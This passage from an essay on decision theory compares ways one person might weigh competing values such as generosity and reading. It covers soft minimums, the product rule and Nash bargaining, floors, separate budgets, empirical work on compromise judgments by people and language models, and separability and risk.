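This looks like a natural way to soften a minimum, but some calculations show that it has two faults.

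One of them appears even when the weights are equal. Set both weights to 1, which keeps A on the same scale as the scores, and suppose that reading has 5 points and generosity has d points more. Then

A = 5 + d / (1 + exp(d))

As d increases from zero, A rises until d is about 1.28 and then falls. Scores of 5 and 6.28 give A = 5.28, while 5 and 10 give only 5.03. This happens because raising the higher score also reduces its weight in the average, and beyond a lead of about 1.28 points the loss of weight has the larger effect. A therefore breaks the Pareto condition, since a person who maximised it would refuse to raise her generosity score from 6.28 to 10 even if her reading score stayed at 5.

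Hammerton discusses a similar problem with balance. It is plausible to prefer 5 units of each of two goods to 3 of one and 8 of the other. It is more controversial to prefer 5 of each to 5 and 10, since adding 5 units of one good takes nothing away from the other, and he takes no position on whether that preference could be right. Armstrong's formula does not go quite that far, because with both weights at 1 the total never falls below the lower score. But it does rank 5 and 6.28 above 5 and 10, which seems just as hard to defend.

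With equal weights, this fault doesn't show up in the ten-hour week. Each extra hour of generosity takes an hour away from reading, so the person can never increase one without reducing the other, and A is highest at five hours of each.

The other fault is that maximizing A can give less time to the value with more weight. With weights of 0.6 for generosity and 0.4 for reading, A is highest at about 4.6 hours of generosity and 5.4 of reading. Four hours of generosity and six of reading score 2.40, while six of generosity and four of reading score 1.84.

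This happens because the weight multiplies a term that already counts for more when its value is behind. A is close to 0.6 times the generosity score when generosity is well behind, and close to 0.4 times the reading score when reading is well behind. When the scores are positive and fairly large, she does better if the value with the larger multiplier falls behind. In the exponential soft minimum, the weights apply to the penalties instead, so raising the weight on generosity never reduces the time it gets.

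Reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, uses the same kind of average. A program often has to combine its estimates for several possible actions into one number for its current situation. Many programs do this with the Boltzmann operator, an average in which higher estimates count for exponentially more. Reversing the sign of the operator's parameter makes lower numbers count for more and gives Armstrong's formula with equal weights.

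*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) shows that learning with the Boltzmann operator can fail to converge. In a test problem with two states and two actions, the estimates from a standard learning algorithm called SARSA never settled. The problem had two stable solutions, and the algorithm kept moving between them. This happened because the Boltzmann operator isn't a non-expansion, which means its output can change by more than any of its inputs do.

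Their replacement, mellowmax, takes the logarithm of an average of exponentials. With a negative parameter, it is the exponential soft minimum with equal weights. Asadi and Littman prove that mellowmax is a non-expansion and that raising any of its inputs never lowers the result. On the same small problem, updates with mellowmax converged quickly to a single solution.

The instability and the violation of the Pareto condition have the same source. In both averages, raising every score by one point raises the result by one point. So if raising generosity alone lowers the result, raising reading alone must sometimes raise the result by more than reading rose. An average of this kind that sometimes falls when a score improves will therefore also sometimes change by more than the score did, even when the change in the score is small.

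The Boltzmann operator can still be useful. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator (2018)* reports that deep Q-networks, programs that use neural networks to estimate the value of actions, got better test scores when the operator replaced the maximum in one part of their training. The average also has a sensible interpretation in that field. If a program picks actions at random, favouring those with higher estimates, then raising a poor action's estimate makes the program pick it more often, which may lower the expected result of the next choice. A person who wants both generosity and reading isn't picking one of them at random, so this interpretation doesn't justify Armstrong's formula.

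These faults don't count for much against his idea, since he offered the formula as "something like" what he wanted, and the exponential soft minimum achieves the same thing without either fault. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, a later post in the same project, he no longer treats the choice of formula as settled. Ideally, he would copy how people actually trade off their preferences at different levels of fulfilment, then find a general formula that fits those exchange rates while smoothing out some of the noise. A soft minimum would be justified only if it fit those rates.

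### When one value is slow to serve

The most serious objection to a strict minimum arises when an hour adds more to one value than to another. Suppose generosity now yields nine points an hour, perhaps because she has found a very effective way to help, while reading still yields one. A strict minimum leads her to level the two scores, so she spends one hour on generosity and nine on reading. She scores 9 on each, whereas ten hours of generosity would have scored 90 on generosity alone.

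A soft minimum gives a less extreme answer unless it is sharp. The calculation is the same as before, except that an hour moved to generosity now adds nine points instead of one:

g = 1 + ln(9a/b) / (10β)

The table gives the results for weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Sharpness | Reading hours when generosity yields 1 point an hour | Reading hours when generosity yields 9 points an hour | Generosity and reading scores in the second case |
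|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 2.5 | 67.6 and 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 32.4 and 6.4 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 11.3 and 8.7 |
| Strict minimum | 5.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 and 9.0 |

In every row, she spends less time helping people once she becomes nine times better at it. At sharpness 0.04, she doesn't read at all when an hour of generosity yields one point, but she starts reading when it yields nine. Under a weighted sum, she would do the opposite and put her time where it achieves the most.

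A defender can reply that hours are the wrong thing to balance. Most people spend a few minutes a day brushing their teeth and about eight hours sleeping, and we don't think they neglect their teeth. If a point stands for the same degree of fulfilment in either value, nine points an hour just means that generosity is quick to fulfil. Once she has fulfilled it well, she can spend the rest of her time on something slower. If a point stands for different degrees of fulfilment in the two values, she has put them on the wrong scales, and correcting the scales may remove the problem.

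How convincing this is depends on what the generosity score measures. Armstrong's second conflict was about the sort of person he wants to be. If one well-spent hour a week is enough to make someone a generous person, wanting to be generous gives her no reason to do ten. But if the score measures how many people she feeds, stopping after an hour leaves many of them hungry so that she can read. The defender can treat those people as a separate concern about how the world goes, and apply a weighted sum to that. She would then need a rule for combining that concern with the one about her own character, and adding the two would restore the case for spending most of the week helping.

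Charles Darwin's life gives a better sense of how much balance people want. His health allowed him at most three hours of work a day, and he found that his science had destroyed his taste for poetry. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall asked who would wish Darwin's work spoiled so that he could keep enjoying Wordsworth. But according to one of his daughters, Darwin said that if he had his life again he would let no day pass without reading a few lines of poetry.

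Hammerton thinks both men were right about different things. He suggests that the meaning of a life depends on the total quantity of goods in it, while how well it goes for the person also depends on balance. Einstein and Marie Curie had very meaningful lives that were far from well-rounded. Hammerton thinks Darwin could have given up some scientific work and still made a substantial contribution, so a more rounded life would probably have been better for him, though less significant. So someone who values balance can still understand a person who chooses the lopsided life.

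Darwin's wish was also very modest. A few lines of poetry take a few minutes to read, and he didn't wish he had been as accomplished a reader as he was a scientist. His regret is a good reason not to let a value disappear, but it gives little support to a sharp soft minimum, which would have moved much of his working day to poetry if his science was the more productive of the two.

Hurka reaches a similarly moderate conclusion. A dilettante may never get far enough in anything to achieve much, but concentrating on one thing has drawbacks too. He combines these facts with the value of balance and concludes that the best life for most people involves moderate specialisation in one or a few goods. So a defender of balance doesn't have to aim for equal scores, and can choose a fairly low sharpness.

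That choice has a drawback, which is clearest when reading does very little for the person. Suppose an illness leaves her so tired that an hour of reading yields only 0.01 points, while an hour of generosity still yields one. At sharpness 1, she spends 4.9 hours a week on reading and gains 0.05 points from it. She would stop reading only if it yielded less than about one point in 15,000 hours. Under a strict minimum, she would spend 9.9 hours a week on it.

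At sharpness 0.1 she sensibly stops reading and spends all ten hours on generosity. But at that sharpness she also stops when an hour of reading yields half a point, down from a full point before she fell ill. Many people would want to keep some reading at that rate. Between these two cases, she has to decide how much generosity she would give up to keep a value that each hour now advances less.

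## The case for products, floors and fair shares

The soft minimum worked badly for the tired reader because it depends on the differences between scores. A person can also keep some of each value by multiplying her scores instead of adding them, setting a minimum for each value, or reserving separate hours for each.

### The product rule

The product rule raises each value score to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and picks the option with the highest total. With weights of 0.6 for generosity and 0.4 for reading, the total is

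P = g^0.6 · r^0.4

When scores are multiplied, the effect of raising one depends on the percentage increase. Going from 1 point of reading to 2 doubles the product P, as does going from 4 to 8, if the other score stays the same. An option that scores zero on either value has a total of zero, so a person who can serve both values never chooses an option that leaves one at zero.

In the ten-hour week, let h be the hours she spends on generosity. At the best division, moving a little time either way makes no difference, which means

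0.6/h = 0.4/(10 − h)

This gives six hours of generosity and four of reading, so the weights are the shares of her time. If generosity starts to yield nine points an hour, P rises by the same factor for every possible division, 9^0.6 or about 3.7, so their ranking stays the same. She still spends six hours and four, now scoring 54 and 4. With only four free hours, she spends 2.4 on generosity and 1.6 on reading, whereas with the soft minimum at sharpness 0.1 she stopped reading altogether.

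The product rule also suits somebody who wants to protect her last few hours of reading but not her fifth. Starting from 5 points of each, she would let reading fall to 4 if generosity rose to 5.8, and to 1 if generosity rose to 14.6. She would need about 68 points of generosity to let reading fall to 0.1, and no amount would make her give up reading entirely.

A product violates the Pareto condition when one value is zero, because ten points of generosity with no reading scores the same as no generosity and no reading.

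### Nash's bargain

The best-known argument for multiplying comes from the mathematician John Nash, who asked in 1950 how two people should divide the gains from a deal if neither gains anything without an agreement. He proposed four conditions. The deal must be on the frontier. If the two people's positions are identical, they must gain equally. Measuring either person's gains in different units must not change the deal. Removing options they would not have chosen must not change it either. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal with the highest product of the two gains.

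The proof works with generosity and reading in place of the two people. We can choose units so that the option with the highest product scores (5, 5). Nash allows gambles between options, so if any option lay above the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), mixing it with (5, 5) would give a higher product. Every available option must therefore lie on or below that line. If everything on or below it were available, the two values would be in identical positions, and the first two conditions would select (5, 5). Removing the unavailable options doesn't change that choice, and neither does going back to the original units.

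Unequal weights replace the equal-gains condition with a different split of the straight frontier, such as 60 to 40. In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended the product from bargainers to a whole society, ranking its possible states by multiplying everybody's gains. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) calls this rule contractualist, meaning that it is meant to find what the parties could agree on, whereas a utilitarian rule maximizes the total.

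It is less clear why a bargaining rule should apply to one person's values, since reading, unlike a person, can't walk away from a bad deal. The condition about units is still attractive to someone who doesn't know how many points of reading equal a point of generosity, although she must also decide what counts as zero for each value. But if she can compare the points, she has to ignore the comparison to satisfy the condition. For example, the tired reader, who gets 0.01 points from an hour of reading, would still read for four hours a week and gain 0.04 points.

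### Bargains across situations

Scott Garrabrant, who studies the mathematics of rational agents, thinks a person can sensibly bargain with herself. In *Geometric Rationality* (2022), he uses the term for methods that tend to maximise a geometric average, such as Nash bargaining and Kelly betting (a rule for choosing how much of one's wealth to stake). He objects to adding values because it can work like a majority vote. If two-thirds of a person wants to save the world and one-third wants to play video games, adding may give all her time to saving the world. The product rule works more like proportional representation and gives gaming a third of her time.

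One of his examples partly answers the complaint about ignoring productivity. A person makes a single plan for five equally likely situations, in which an hour spent saving the world achieves 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units of good. If the plan counts gaming as one value, measured by total gaming time across the five situations, the product is highest when the person only games in the two situations where work achieves the least and only works in the other three.

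But the person in the fifth situation gets no fun from games she would have played in the first. Garrabrant therefore treats gaming in each situation as a separate value with a fifth of gaming's weight. Under the best plan, she now spends 0, 50, 67, 75 and 80 per cent of her time saving the world, going from the least useful situation to the most useful. Separating the values this way resembles Armstrong's distinction between preferences about the world and preferences about oneself. She may not care in which situation the good gets done, but she wants to have fun in whichever one she is in.

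The plan is less balanced when the situations differ more. If an hour achieves 100 units in one situation and only 1 in each of the other four, she spends about 91 per cent of her time on saving the world in the first situation and none in the others. That is sensible if she only cares about the expected good, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to be generous in whatever life she actually leads.

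Garrabrant's plans can also involve chance. If each value is averaged before multiplying, a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) beats either outcome alone, which scores zero. The same was true when averaging came before taking the minimum. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a later reconstruction of Garrabrant's ideas, treats such mixtures as crucial to the benefits of his approach. Preferring them violates Harsanyi's premise that the whole follows expected utility, a premise Garrabrant openly rejects.

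This seems to conflict with his treatment of gaming. A person whose coin has landed on generosity gets no more from the reading she might have done than the world-saver gets from games in another situation. If reading under each outcome counts as a separate value, the coin toss also scores zero. So chance is a better way to share between two goals for the world than between two parts of a person's life.

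### One family of rules

Adding, multiplying and taking the strict minimum all belong to one family. Its single parameter, α (alpha), measures inequality aversion, or how strongly the rule favours the value that is behind. Moore and colleagues take the family from a textbook by the economist Hervé Moulin. With weights a and b, a person maximises

( a·g^(1−α) + b·r^(1−α) ) / (1 − α)

When α is 0, this is the weighted sum. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so we use the product rule there. The rankings approach the product rule's as α approaches 1 from either side. As α goes to infinity, the ranking approaches that of the strict minimum.

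In the ten-hour week, if an hour of generosity yields y points and an hour of reading yields one, the ratio of generosity hours to reading hours is (1.5 · y^(1−α))^(1/α).

| Inequality aversion | Reading hours when generosity yields 1 point an hour | Reading hours when generosity yields 9 points an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weighted sum) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 (product rule) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
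| 2 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Infinity (strict minimum) | 5.0 | 9.0 |

As she gets better at generosity, an hour of it earns more points, but each extra point counts for less because the score is already high. At 1 these two effects cancel out. Below 1 the first is stronger, so she spends more time on generosity as she improves, and above 1 she spends less.

Values between 0 and 1 therefore look promising for the tired reader. At 0.5, she reads for under three minutes a week when an hour of reading yields 0.01 points, and for 1.8 hours when it yields half a point. She gives up very little generosity when reading is nearly useless, but still reads a reasonable amount when it is only somewhat harder. The exponential soft minimum did not produce both results at either sharpness level in the earlier example.

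These rules also avoid the product rule's fault at zero. When α is below 1, ten points of generosity and no reading ranks above having neither. But they protect less against neglecting one value. When α is 0.1, the person with the original ten-hour week reads for only ten minutes, which would hardly satisfy someone who wants reading to be part of her life.

### Floors

She could deal with that directly by deciding how much reading is enough and setting a floor, which is a minimum score for a value. She then chooses the option with the highest weighted sum among those that meet every floor. With a floor of 2 points for each value and one point an hour, she spends eight hours on generosity and two on reading. If generosity becomes nine times as productive, she keeps the same division and scores 72 and 2. She still does some reading, and she doesn't spend less time helping people because she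 has become better at it.

The difficulty is at the threshold. An option with 2 points of reading and 3 of generosity ranks above one with 1.99 points of reading and 50 of generosity. Once she has her 2 points, though, she would trade three further points of reading for slightly more than two of generosity. It is hard to believe that a minute of reading matters so much more just below the threshold than just above it.

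Her behaviour can also jump. If her reading slows from half a point an hour to a quarter, the time she needs to reach its floor rises from four hours a week to eight. She needs the remaining two hours to reach the floor for generosity, so if reading gets any slower, she can't meet both floors and the rule needs a backup. If the backup is to drop the floor for reading, she goes from eight hours of reading a week to none.

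Another way to protect every value is to rank options by their worst-served value, then break ties by the next worst, and so on. Philosophers associate this rule with John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the people who are worst off. The strict minimum treats (5, 5) and (5, 9) as equal, but this rule prefers (5, 9) because its next-worst value is higher.

The tie-break matters more when one value can't be improved. If the person also values playing the violin, but an injury has fixed that score at zero, then neither the strict minimum nor the product can rank her options, because they all score zero. Under worst-first ranking, she moves on to whichever of generosity and reading is further behind.

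But with worst-first ranking, as with the strict minimum, no gain in a higher score can make up for a drop in the lowest one. Five points each of generosity and reading rank above 1,000 points of generosity and 4.99 of reading. A floor at least limits that kind of priority to scores below the threshold.

### Separate budgets

A person can avoid comparing scores by dividing her time. She sets aside six hours for generosity and four for reading, and uses each block of time as well as she can. In the simple week, this gives the same division as the product rule, and she doesn't need a formula.

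Budgets also make it less important how she describes her values. If she splits generosity into two values, helping neighbours and volunteering, each can take three of generosity's six hours, and reading still has four. Splitting a value can have a much larger effect when she adds weighted scores. If she divides generosity's weight into 0.3 for each part, reading's 0.4 becomes the largest weight and takes the whole week. If the weights are exchange rates, she shouldn't divide them this way, because a point of generosity is worth as much under either description. But people who give their values percentages often mean shares.

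The drawback of separate budgets is that they don't allow trades between values. Suppose five of her ten hours are at the weekend and five on weekdays, and that generosity and reading now have equal shares. A weekend hour yields 2 points for generosity, because charities need volunteers then, but only half a point for reading. A weekday hour yields the reverse. If she splits each kind of hour equally between the two values, both score 6.25. If she gives all the weekend hours to generosity and all the weekday hours to reading, both score 10.

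One way to allow such swaps is an imaginary market. Each value gets tokens in proportion to its weight and spends them on the hours that raise its score most per token, at prices that leave no hours unsold. A theorem that goes back to Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale in 1959 implies that, when scores rise in proportion to the hours bought, this market divides the hours in the way that gives the highest weighted product of scores. In that case, following the product rule amounts to giving each value its fair share of the hours and then allowing free trade.

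Trading hours between values still misses activities that serve both at once. Reading aloud at a care home might yield 0.8 points an hour for generosity and 0.8 for reading. A person with separate budgets would not spend either one on it, because she can earn a full point an hour for either value elsewhere. Yet in the original week, ten hours of it would score 8 and 8, compared with 6 and 4 from separate budgets. Keeping the budgets strictly apart can therefore leave her with less of both values. She would do better to treat the shares as a starting point and look for changes that improve both scores.

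### What people choose as a compromise

Whether people prefer multiplying to adding is partly an empirical question. Moore and colleagues asked participants to imagine advising a local health department on three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups. Depending on the version, the proposals would shorten waits for an appointment or journeys, lower the cost of a visit, or lengthen lives. Participants chose the "best compromise".

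In the focused set of scenarios, every group gained 1, 51 or 101 units from each proposal. The sum and the product favoured different proposals in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios, or 0.8 per cent. The researchers sampled 18 of these, along with others where the two rules agreed. They also built a random set with gains from 1 to 101, in which the rules disagreed about 17 per cent of the time.

The numbers are difficult to take in, so some participants saw charts. One chart showed the sum of the gains as the area of a proposal's bars, and another showed their product as the volume of a box. Participants saw the area chart, the volume chart, both or neither, with 102 people in each condition. All were adults in the United States recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Only 646 of 3,239 applicants passed the required chart-reading test.

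In the focused cases where the rules disagreed, 76 per cent of answers from people with the area chart matched the product and 12 per cent matched the sum. In the other two chart conditions, 67 and 73 per cent matched the product. Without a chart, 54 per cent matched the product, 17 per cent matched the sum, and 29 per cent were for a proposal that neither rule favoured. The random set showed the same trend.

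The area chart result is the most impressive, because people rejected the sum even when they could see it. The answers from participants without charts are harder to interpret, because when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42 per cent of them chose it, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

The focused cases are also much narrower than they look, because with gains of 1, 51 and 101 the sum and the product can disagree in only one way. The sum is higher when two groups gain 101 and the third gains 1, while the product is higher when all three gain 51. A participant who just liked equal treatment would choose the option with the higher product every time.

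Moore and colleagues compared the product with other rules that penalize inequality, including a sum with a penalty for differences between groups. Participants preferred the product's proposal wherever it differed from the penalized sum's, but at two of the penalty levels tested, 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the two rules always gave the same proposal. People who seemed to be multiplying may therefore have been adding and then subtracting a penalty for inequality.

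The researchers also report a strong preference for the product over the strict minimum. The focused set can't provide much support for this, because with only those three possible gains, the proposal with the highest product always has the highest minimum too, although others may tie with it on the minimum. Worst-first ranking also puts every possible proposal in exactly the same order as the product. Only the random set can properly separate these rules. An earlier experiment by Bruner, which Moore and colleagues discuss, found that people preferred the highest total to the highest minimum. The two studies suggest that many people want something between a sum and a minimum, but they don't single out the product.

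Moore and colleagues gave the same choices to language models, with written calculations in place of the charts. In the focused disagreements, GPT-4 matched the product 83 to 93 per cent of the time and never matched the sum. Claude 3 did much the same, while the older, weaker davinci-002 did no better than chance. But when one option scored highest on both the sum and the product, GPT-4 chose it only 40 to 65 per cent of the time, and clearly beat chance only when it had the description of the product. People with charts chose that option 64 to 76 per cent of the time.

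GPT-4 could do both calculations when asked to, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the gap. It may have picked the most even proposal, which would agree perfectly with the product in some cases and be mistaken in others. *Perceptions of Compromise* (Moore, Levine and Choi, 2024), a one-page summary of the research, reports only that people and capable models both prefer the contractualist approach. The fuller results give less reason to think that these models, now several generations old, shared people's idea of a compromise.

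The study is weaker evidence about how one person should combine her own values. Moore and colleagues note that the same formulas apply within an individual, such as one who wants a burger but worries about animal welfare, though the assumptions behind them may not. Members of a group that gains almost nothing could complain that others did well at their expense, whereas a person who chooses generosity and leaves almost nothing for reading is the same person who misses the books. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged even splits. Moore and colleagues told the language models that several parties might have to accept slightly worse outcomes to balance the group's desires.

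A dataset from the Value Kaleidoscope project comes closer to conflicts between values. The project's AI system lists the values for and against an action and estimates how relevant each one is. Moore and colleagues found that the sum and the product gave different results in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5 per cent. In one such case, Owen wants to patch things up between his friend Jake and Jake's girlfriend by sending her flowers in Jake's name. The product favours sending them, but the sum comes out against it because of values such as honesty and the girlfriend's right not to be deceived.

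This shows that the choice of rule can change a verdict about values, but not which verdict people would accept. To learn whether people multiply their own values, researchers would have to ask them to rank weeks of their own lives, including some with a lot of generosity and almost no reading.

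## Whether a soft minimum is only a sum with diminishing returns

Someone who prefers a mixed week to either extreme might be using a soft minimum, or she might be adding scores that have diminishing returns. If no risk is involved, the two methods can give the same ranking, so we couldn't tell which she was using even from a complete ranking of her weeks.

### One ranking, two descriptions

The exponential soft minimum averages the penalties for generosity and reading, then converts the average into a score. The conversion never changes which option comes first, because a smaller average penalty always gives a higher score. The option with the highest soft minimum is therefore also the one with the highest value of

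−a·exp(−βg) − b·exp(−βr)

This is a sum with one term for each value. Each term rises with that value's score, but more slowly as the score gets higher. With more values, the total is the sum of −w·exp(−βu), where u is a value's score and w is its weight.

In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong remarks that a smooth minimum can also be seen as strong diminishing returns to any one preference. At sharpness 1, the first point of reading adds about 8,100 times as much to the sum as the tenth, but at sharpness 0.1 it adds only about 2.5 times as much.

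The product rule is also equivalent to a sum. When both scores are positive, the option with the highest product also has the highest value of 0.6·ln(g) + 0.4·ln(r), so a person who multiplies her scores would divide every week in the same way as a person who adds the logarithms.

Not every minimum can be rewritten as a sum with diminishing returns. In such a sum, the rate at which a person would exchange generosity for reading is a number that depends only on her generosity, divided by a number that depends only on her reading. The exponential soft minimum has a rate of this form, a·exp(−βg) divided by b·exp(−βr). The strict minimum and Armstrong's 2019 formula do not.

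Sums are also more flexible, because each value can have its own curve. Exercise might stop mattering after two hours while reading stays rewarding for ten. The exponential soft minimum applies the same sharpness to every value, so getting this effect requires changing the scores themselves. For choices without risk, then, someone who defends adding can accept everything the exponential soft minimum recommends and still have more curves to choose from.

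### What separability asks

In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu proved a theorem that explains why so many rules turn out to be sums. A ranking of options with three or more values can be written as a sum, with one term for each value, if it meets certain conditions. The most important is separability, meaning that the trade-offs within any group of values do not depend on the levels of the others. For example, if a person would give up two points of reading for one of generosity, she would do so whether she saw her friends every day or hadn't seen them for months.

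The other, more technical conditions are that the ranking is complete, consistent and continuous, that every value matters, and that every combination of scores is possible. Continuity is needed to rule out rankings like worst-first, which is separable but can't be represented by any sum, because no gain in a higher score makes up for even the smallest loss in the lowest one.

W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that a person doesn't have to check every group. Suppose her values are generosity, reading and friendship. If the trade-off between generosity and reading doesn't depend on friendship, and the trade-off between reading and friendship doesn't depend on generosity, then the trade-off between generosity and friendship doesn't depend on reading.

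With only two values, separability is a weak condition because no third value can affect the trade-off between them, so a sum needs a different condition. Suppose raising generosity from 2 to 4 makes up for reading falling from 6 to 5, and raising generosity from 4 to 7 makes up for reading falling from 8 to 6. Then raising generosity from 2 to 7 must make up for reading falling from 8 to 5.

Debreu's theorem allows the terms in a sum to rise at a changing rate. It supports adding curved scores, which may lead to a varied week, but gives no support for awarding one point for every hour.

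Separability looks wrong when having more of one good makes another more valuable. Suppose a woman has married into a family in Lisbon who speak only Portuguese. She values speaking the language well, spending time with the family, and reading. She might give up most of her reading time to improve her Portuguese if she sees the family every month, but very little if she never sees them. Because the trade-off between Portuguese and reading depends on her time with the family, no sum of the three scores can describe her preferences, however quickly the returns diminish. An exponential soft minimum of all three can't describe them either, because it ranks sure options in the same way as a sum with diminishing returns.

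She could combine Portuguese and family time first, perhaps with a soft minimum, and then add the result to her reading score. A defender of adding might reply that Portuguese and family time are both means to a single value, closeness to the family. That seems right in this case, though it again keeps the sum by changing the list of values.

Armstrong suggested a smooth minimum for preferences about oneself and a sum for preferences about the world. Under this proposal, the effect of a gain in one preference about oneself depends on the others. Suppose a person adds her score for reducing poverty to an exponential soft minimum of her scores for generosity and reading, with equal weights and a sharpness of 1. If she has 5 points of each, a little more generosity raises the soft minimum by half as much as it raises her generosity score. If reading falls to 2, it raises the soft minimum by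 only about a twentieth as much as it raises her generosity score.

She would then accept much less progress against poverty for the same loss of generosity, just because she had not been reading. No sum of the three scores, with or without diminishing returns, can reproduce this, so Armstrong's mixed rule does more than apply diminishing returns, even when no risk is involved. But this extra feature is hard to defend, because missing out on books might be a reason to read more, but it is hardly a reason to care less about generosity relative to reducing poverty.

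### A sure thing or a coin toss

The two descriptions also differ under risk. A rule for ranking options with certain outcomes doesn't determine how to rank gambles, because the person can either average each value's scores and then apply the rule, or apply the rule to each outcome and then average the results.

The table compares 5 points each of generosity and reading for certain with two gambles. "One or the other" is an even chance of 10 points of generosity and 0 of reading, or the reverse. "Both or neither" is an even chance of 10 points of each or 0 of each. Each entry is the number of points of each value, received for certain, that a person using the rule would consider as good as that option. The weights are equal and the sharpness is 1.

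| Rule | Sure 5 and 5 | One or the other | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Soft minimum of the average scores | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average of the soft minimums | 5 | 0.69 | 5 |
| Average of the sum with diminishing returns | 5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A person who averages first is indifferent between the sure thing and either gamble. This fits badly with Armstrong's wish to be very likely to do some of each, because she has no chance of doing both in the "one or the other" gamble.

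Averaging first has a better-known defence when the scores belong to different people. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used it to object to Harsanyi's theorem. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) retells Diamond's example with two people, Ann and Bob, and one prize worth 4 points. Giving the prize to Ann and tossing a coin for it have the same expected total, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

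Someone who applies a soft minimum to each outcome is indifferent too, because one person gets 4 and the other gets nothing whichever way the coin falls. Fleurbaey's reply to Diamond is that if fair chances matter, then losing a fair lottery is a different outcome from never having had a chance, so the scores should differ. This makes sense for Bob, but it is much harder to apply to reading, because an activity can't be treated unfairly.

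Fleurbaey also shows that averaging first can lead to a strange choice. He imagines a change in climate with two possible results. In one, people near the poles gain and people at low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse is true. Either result is far more unequal than the world without the change. But if everybody's chances of gaining and losing balance out, a person who averages first considers the change harmless, even though she is certain she will judge its result bad.

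The same thing can happen with generosity and reading. Someone who takes the soft minimum of the average scores prefers "one or the other" to 4.9 points of each for certain. But she knows that once the coin has landed, she will consider herself no better off than with 0.69 points of each, and she might then want to toss it again. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who defended averaging first, answered that people can work out expected scores at one relevant time, before the toss, so they don't need a second toss. That removes the endless tossing, but she still chose a gamble she was certain to regret.

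### Both or neither

A person who averages soft minimums and a person who averages a sum with diminishing returns, the last two rules in the table, both prefer 5 and 5 for certain to "one or the other", so that preference doesn't show which rule someone uses. They disagree about "both or neither", but they value "one or the other" equally because they agree about sure options, and both rate (10, 0) and (0, 10) as equivalent to 0.69 points of each value.

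As in the argument for Harsanyi's theorem, each value has the same chances in both gambles, so they are equally good under any sum, however the returns diminish between 0 and 10. But the average soft minimum is 5 for "both or neither" and about 0.69 for "one or the other". At sharpness 0.1 the gap is smaller, with averages of 5 and 3.8.

The gap comes from different attitudes to risk. A person who adds values with diminishing returns considers a coin toss between ten points of reading and none a bad gamble, whatever happens to generosity. A person who averages soft minimums objects to outcomes in which one value is much higher than the other. In "both or neither" the two values are always equal, so she values its even chance of 10 or 0 at 5.

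Armstrong's remarks fit both views. If he wants to be very likely to do some of each, "both or neither" is better, since it gives him an even chance of doing both and "one or the other" gives him no chance. But he also says he would complain if he never read again or was never generous again. "One or the other" is certain to give him one of these complaints, while "both or neither" gives him an even chance of both. If the complaints are equally serious and add up, he should be indifferent between the two gambles, as a sum implies.

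People who care about balance may even prefer "one or the other". *Evaluating risky prospects* (Bovens 2014) compares two food risks that each threaten three people. Under the first, there is a one in three chance that all three die. Under the second, exactly one of them will die, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each person's risk is one in three in both cases, but the first is worse for somebody who wants to avoid a catastrophe, and the second is worse for somebody who wants to avoid inequality. Bovens thinks the answer depends on what is at stake. Avoiding a catastrophe may matter more if the worst outcome is death, and avoiding inequality may matter more if it is a ruinous medical bill.

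A year with neither generosity nor reading could be very bad for someone. If she fears that more than a lopsided year, she has reason to prefer "one or the other", even though she would choose a guaranteed balanced year over either.

Fleurbaey makes the best case for averaging soft minimums. He wants a rule for groups that meets three conditions. If one gamble turns out at least as well as another in every outcome, it should rank at least as high. If everyone fares equally well in every outcome, the ranking should follow their expected scores. If a sure option is better for everyone, it should rank higher.

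He proves that such a rule must average what economists call the equally distributed equivalent, the level that would be as good as the actual distribution if everybody had it. An exponential soft minimum is such a level, because equal scores of x always give x. A sum with diminishing returns breaks the second condition, because it makes a group more cautious than any of its members, even when they all face the same outcome.

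For one person, how convincing this is depends on how she views each value alone. If a sure five points of reading is as good to her as an even chance of ten or none, and the same holds for generosity, 0.69 seems too low a value for "both or neither". If she is cautious even when only reading is at stake, her scores should already have diminishing returns, and Fleurbaey's condition applies to those corrected scores.

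However, averaging soft minimums makes her attitude to risk depend on values that her choice can't affect. Suppose she also values playing the violin, and all three values have equal weights. If her violin score is fixed at 10, she prefers "both or neither" to a sure 3 points each of generosity and reading. If an injury has fixed it at 0, she prefers the sure 3 points, because the soft minimum can't rise above 1.1 and getting "both" adds little. It is hard to see why being unable to play the violin should make her more cautious about reading. Under a sum, with or without diminishing returns, her violin score doesn't affect this choice.

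Fleurbaey acknowledges a similar problem for groups, where a decision about future people could depend on how well the dead lived. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that any rule in his class that ignores the dead must be either utilitarian or of a special multiplicative form. Averaging a product has a similar advantage for the injured violinist, because a fixed violin score above zero multiplies every option's total by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

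A defender of adding can also match the soft minimum by putting balance on the list of values. With equal weights and a sharpness of 1, (10, 0) has an average score of 5 and a soft minimum of 0.69, so she can get the soft minimum by adding a balance score of −4.31 to the average. The total is now a sum, but Debreu's theorem requires every combination of scores to be possible, and here any given scores for generosity and reading allow only one balance score. Because balance depends entirely on the other two scores, we learn very little about the rule by calling it a sum.

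### Additive independence

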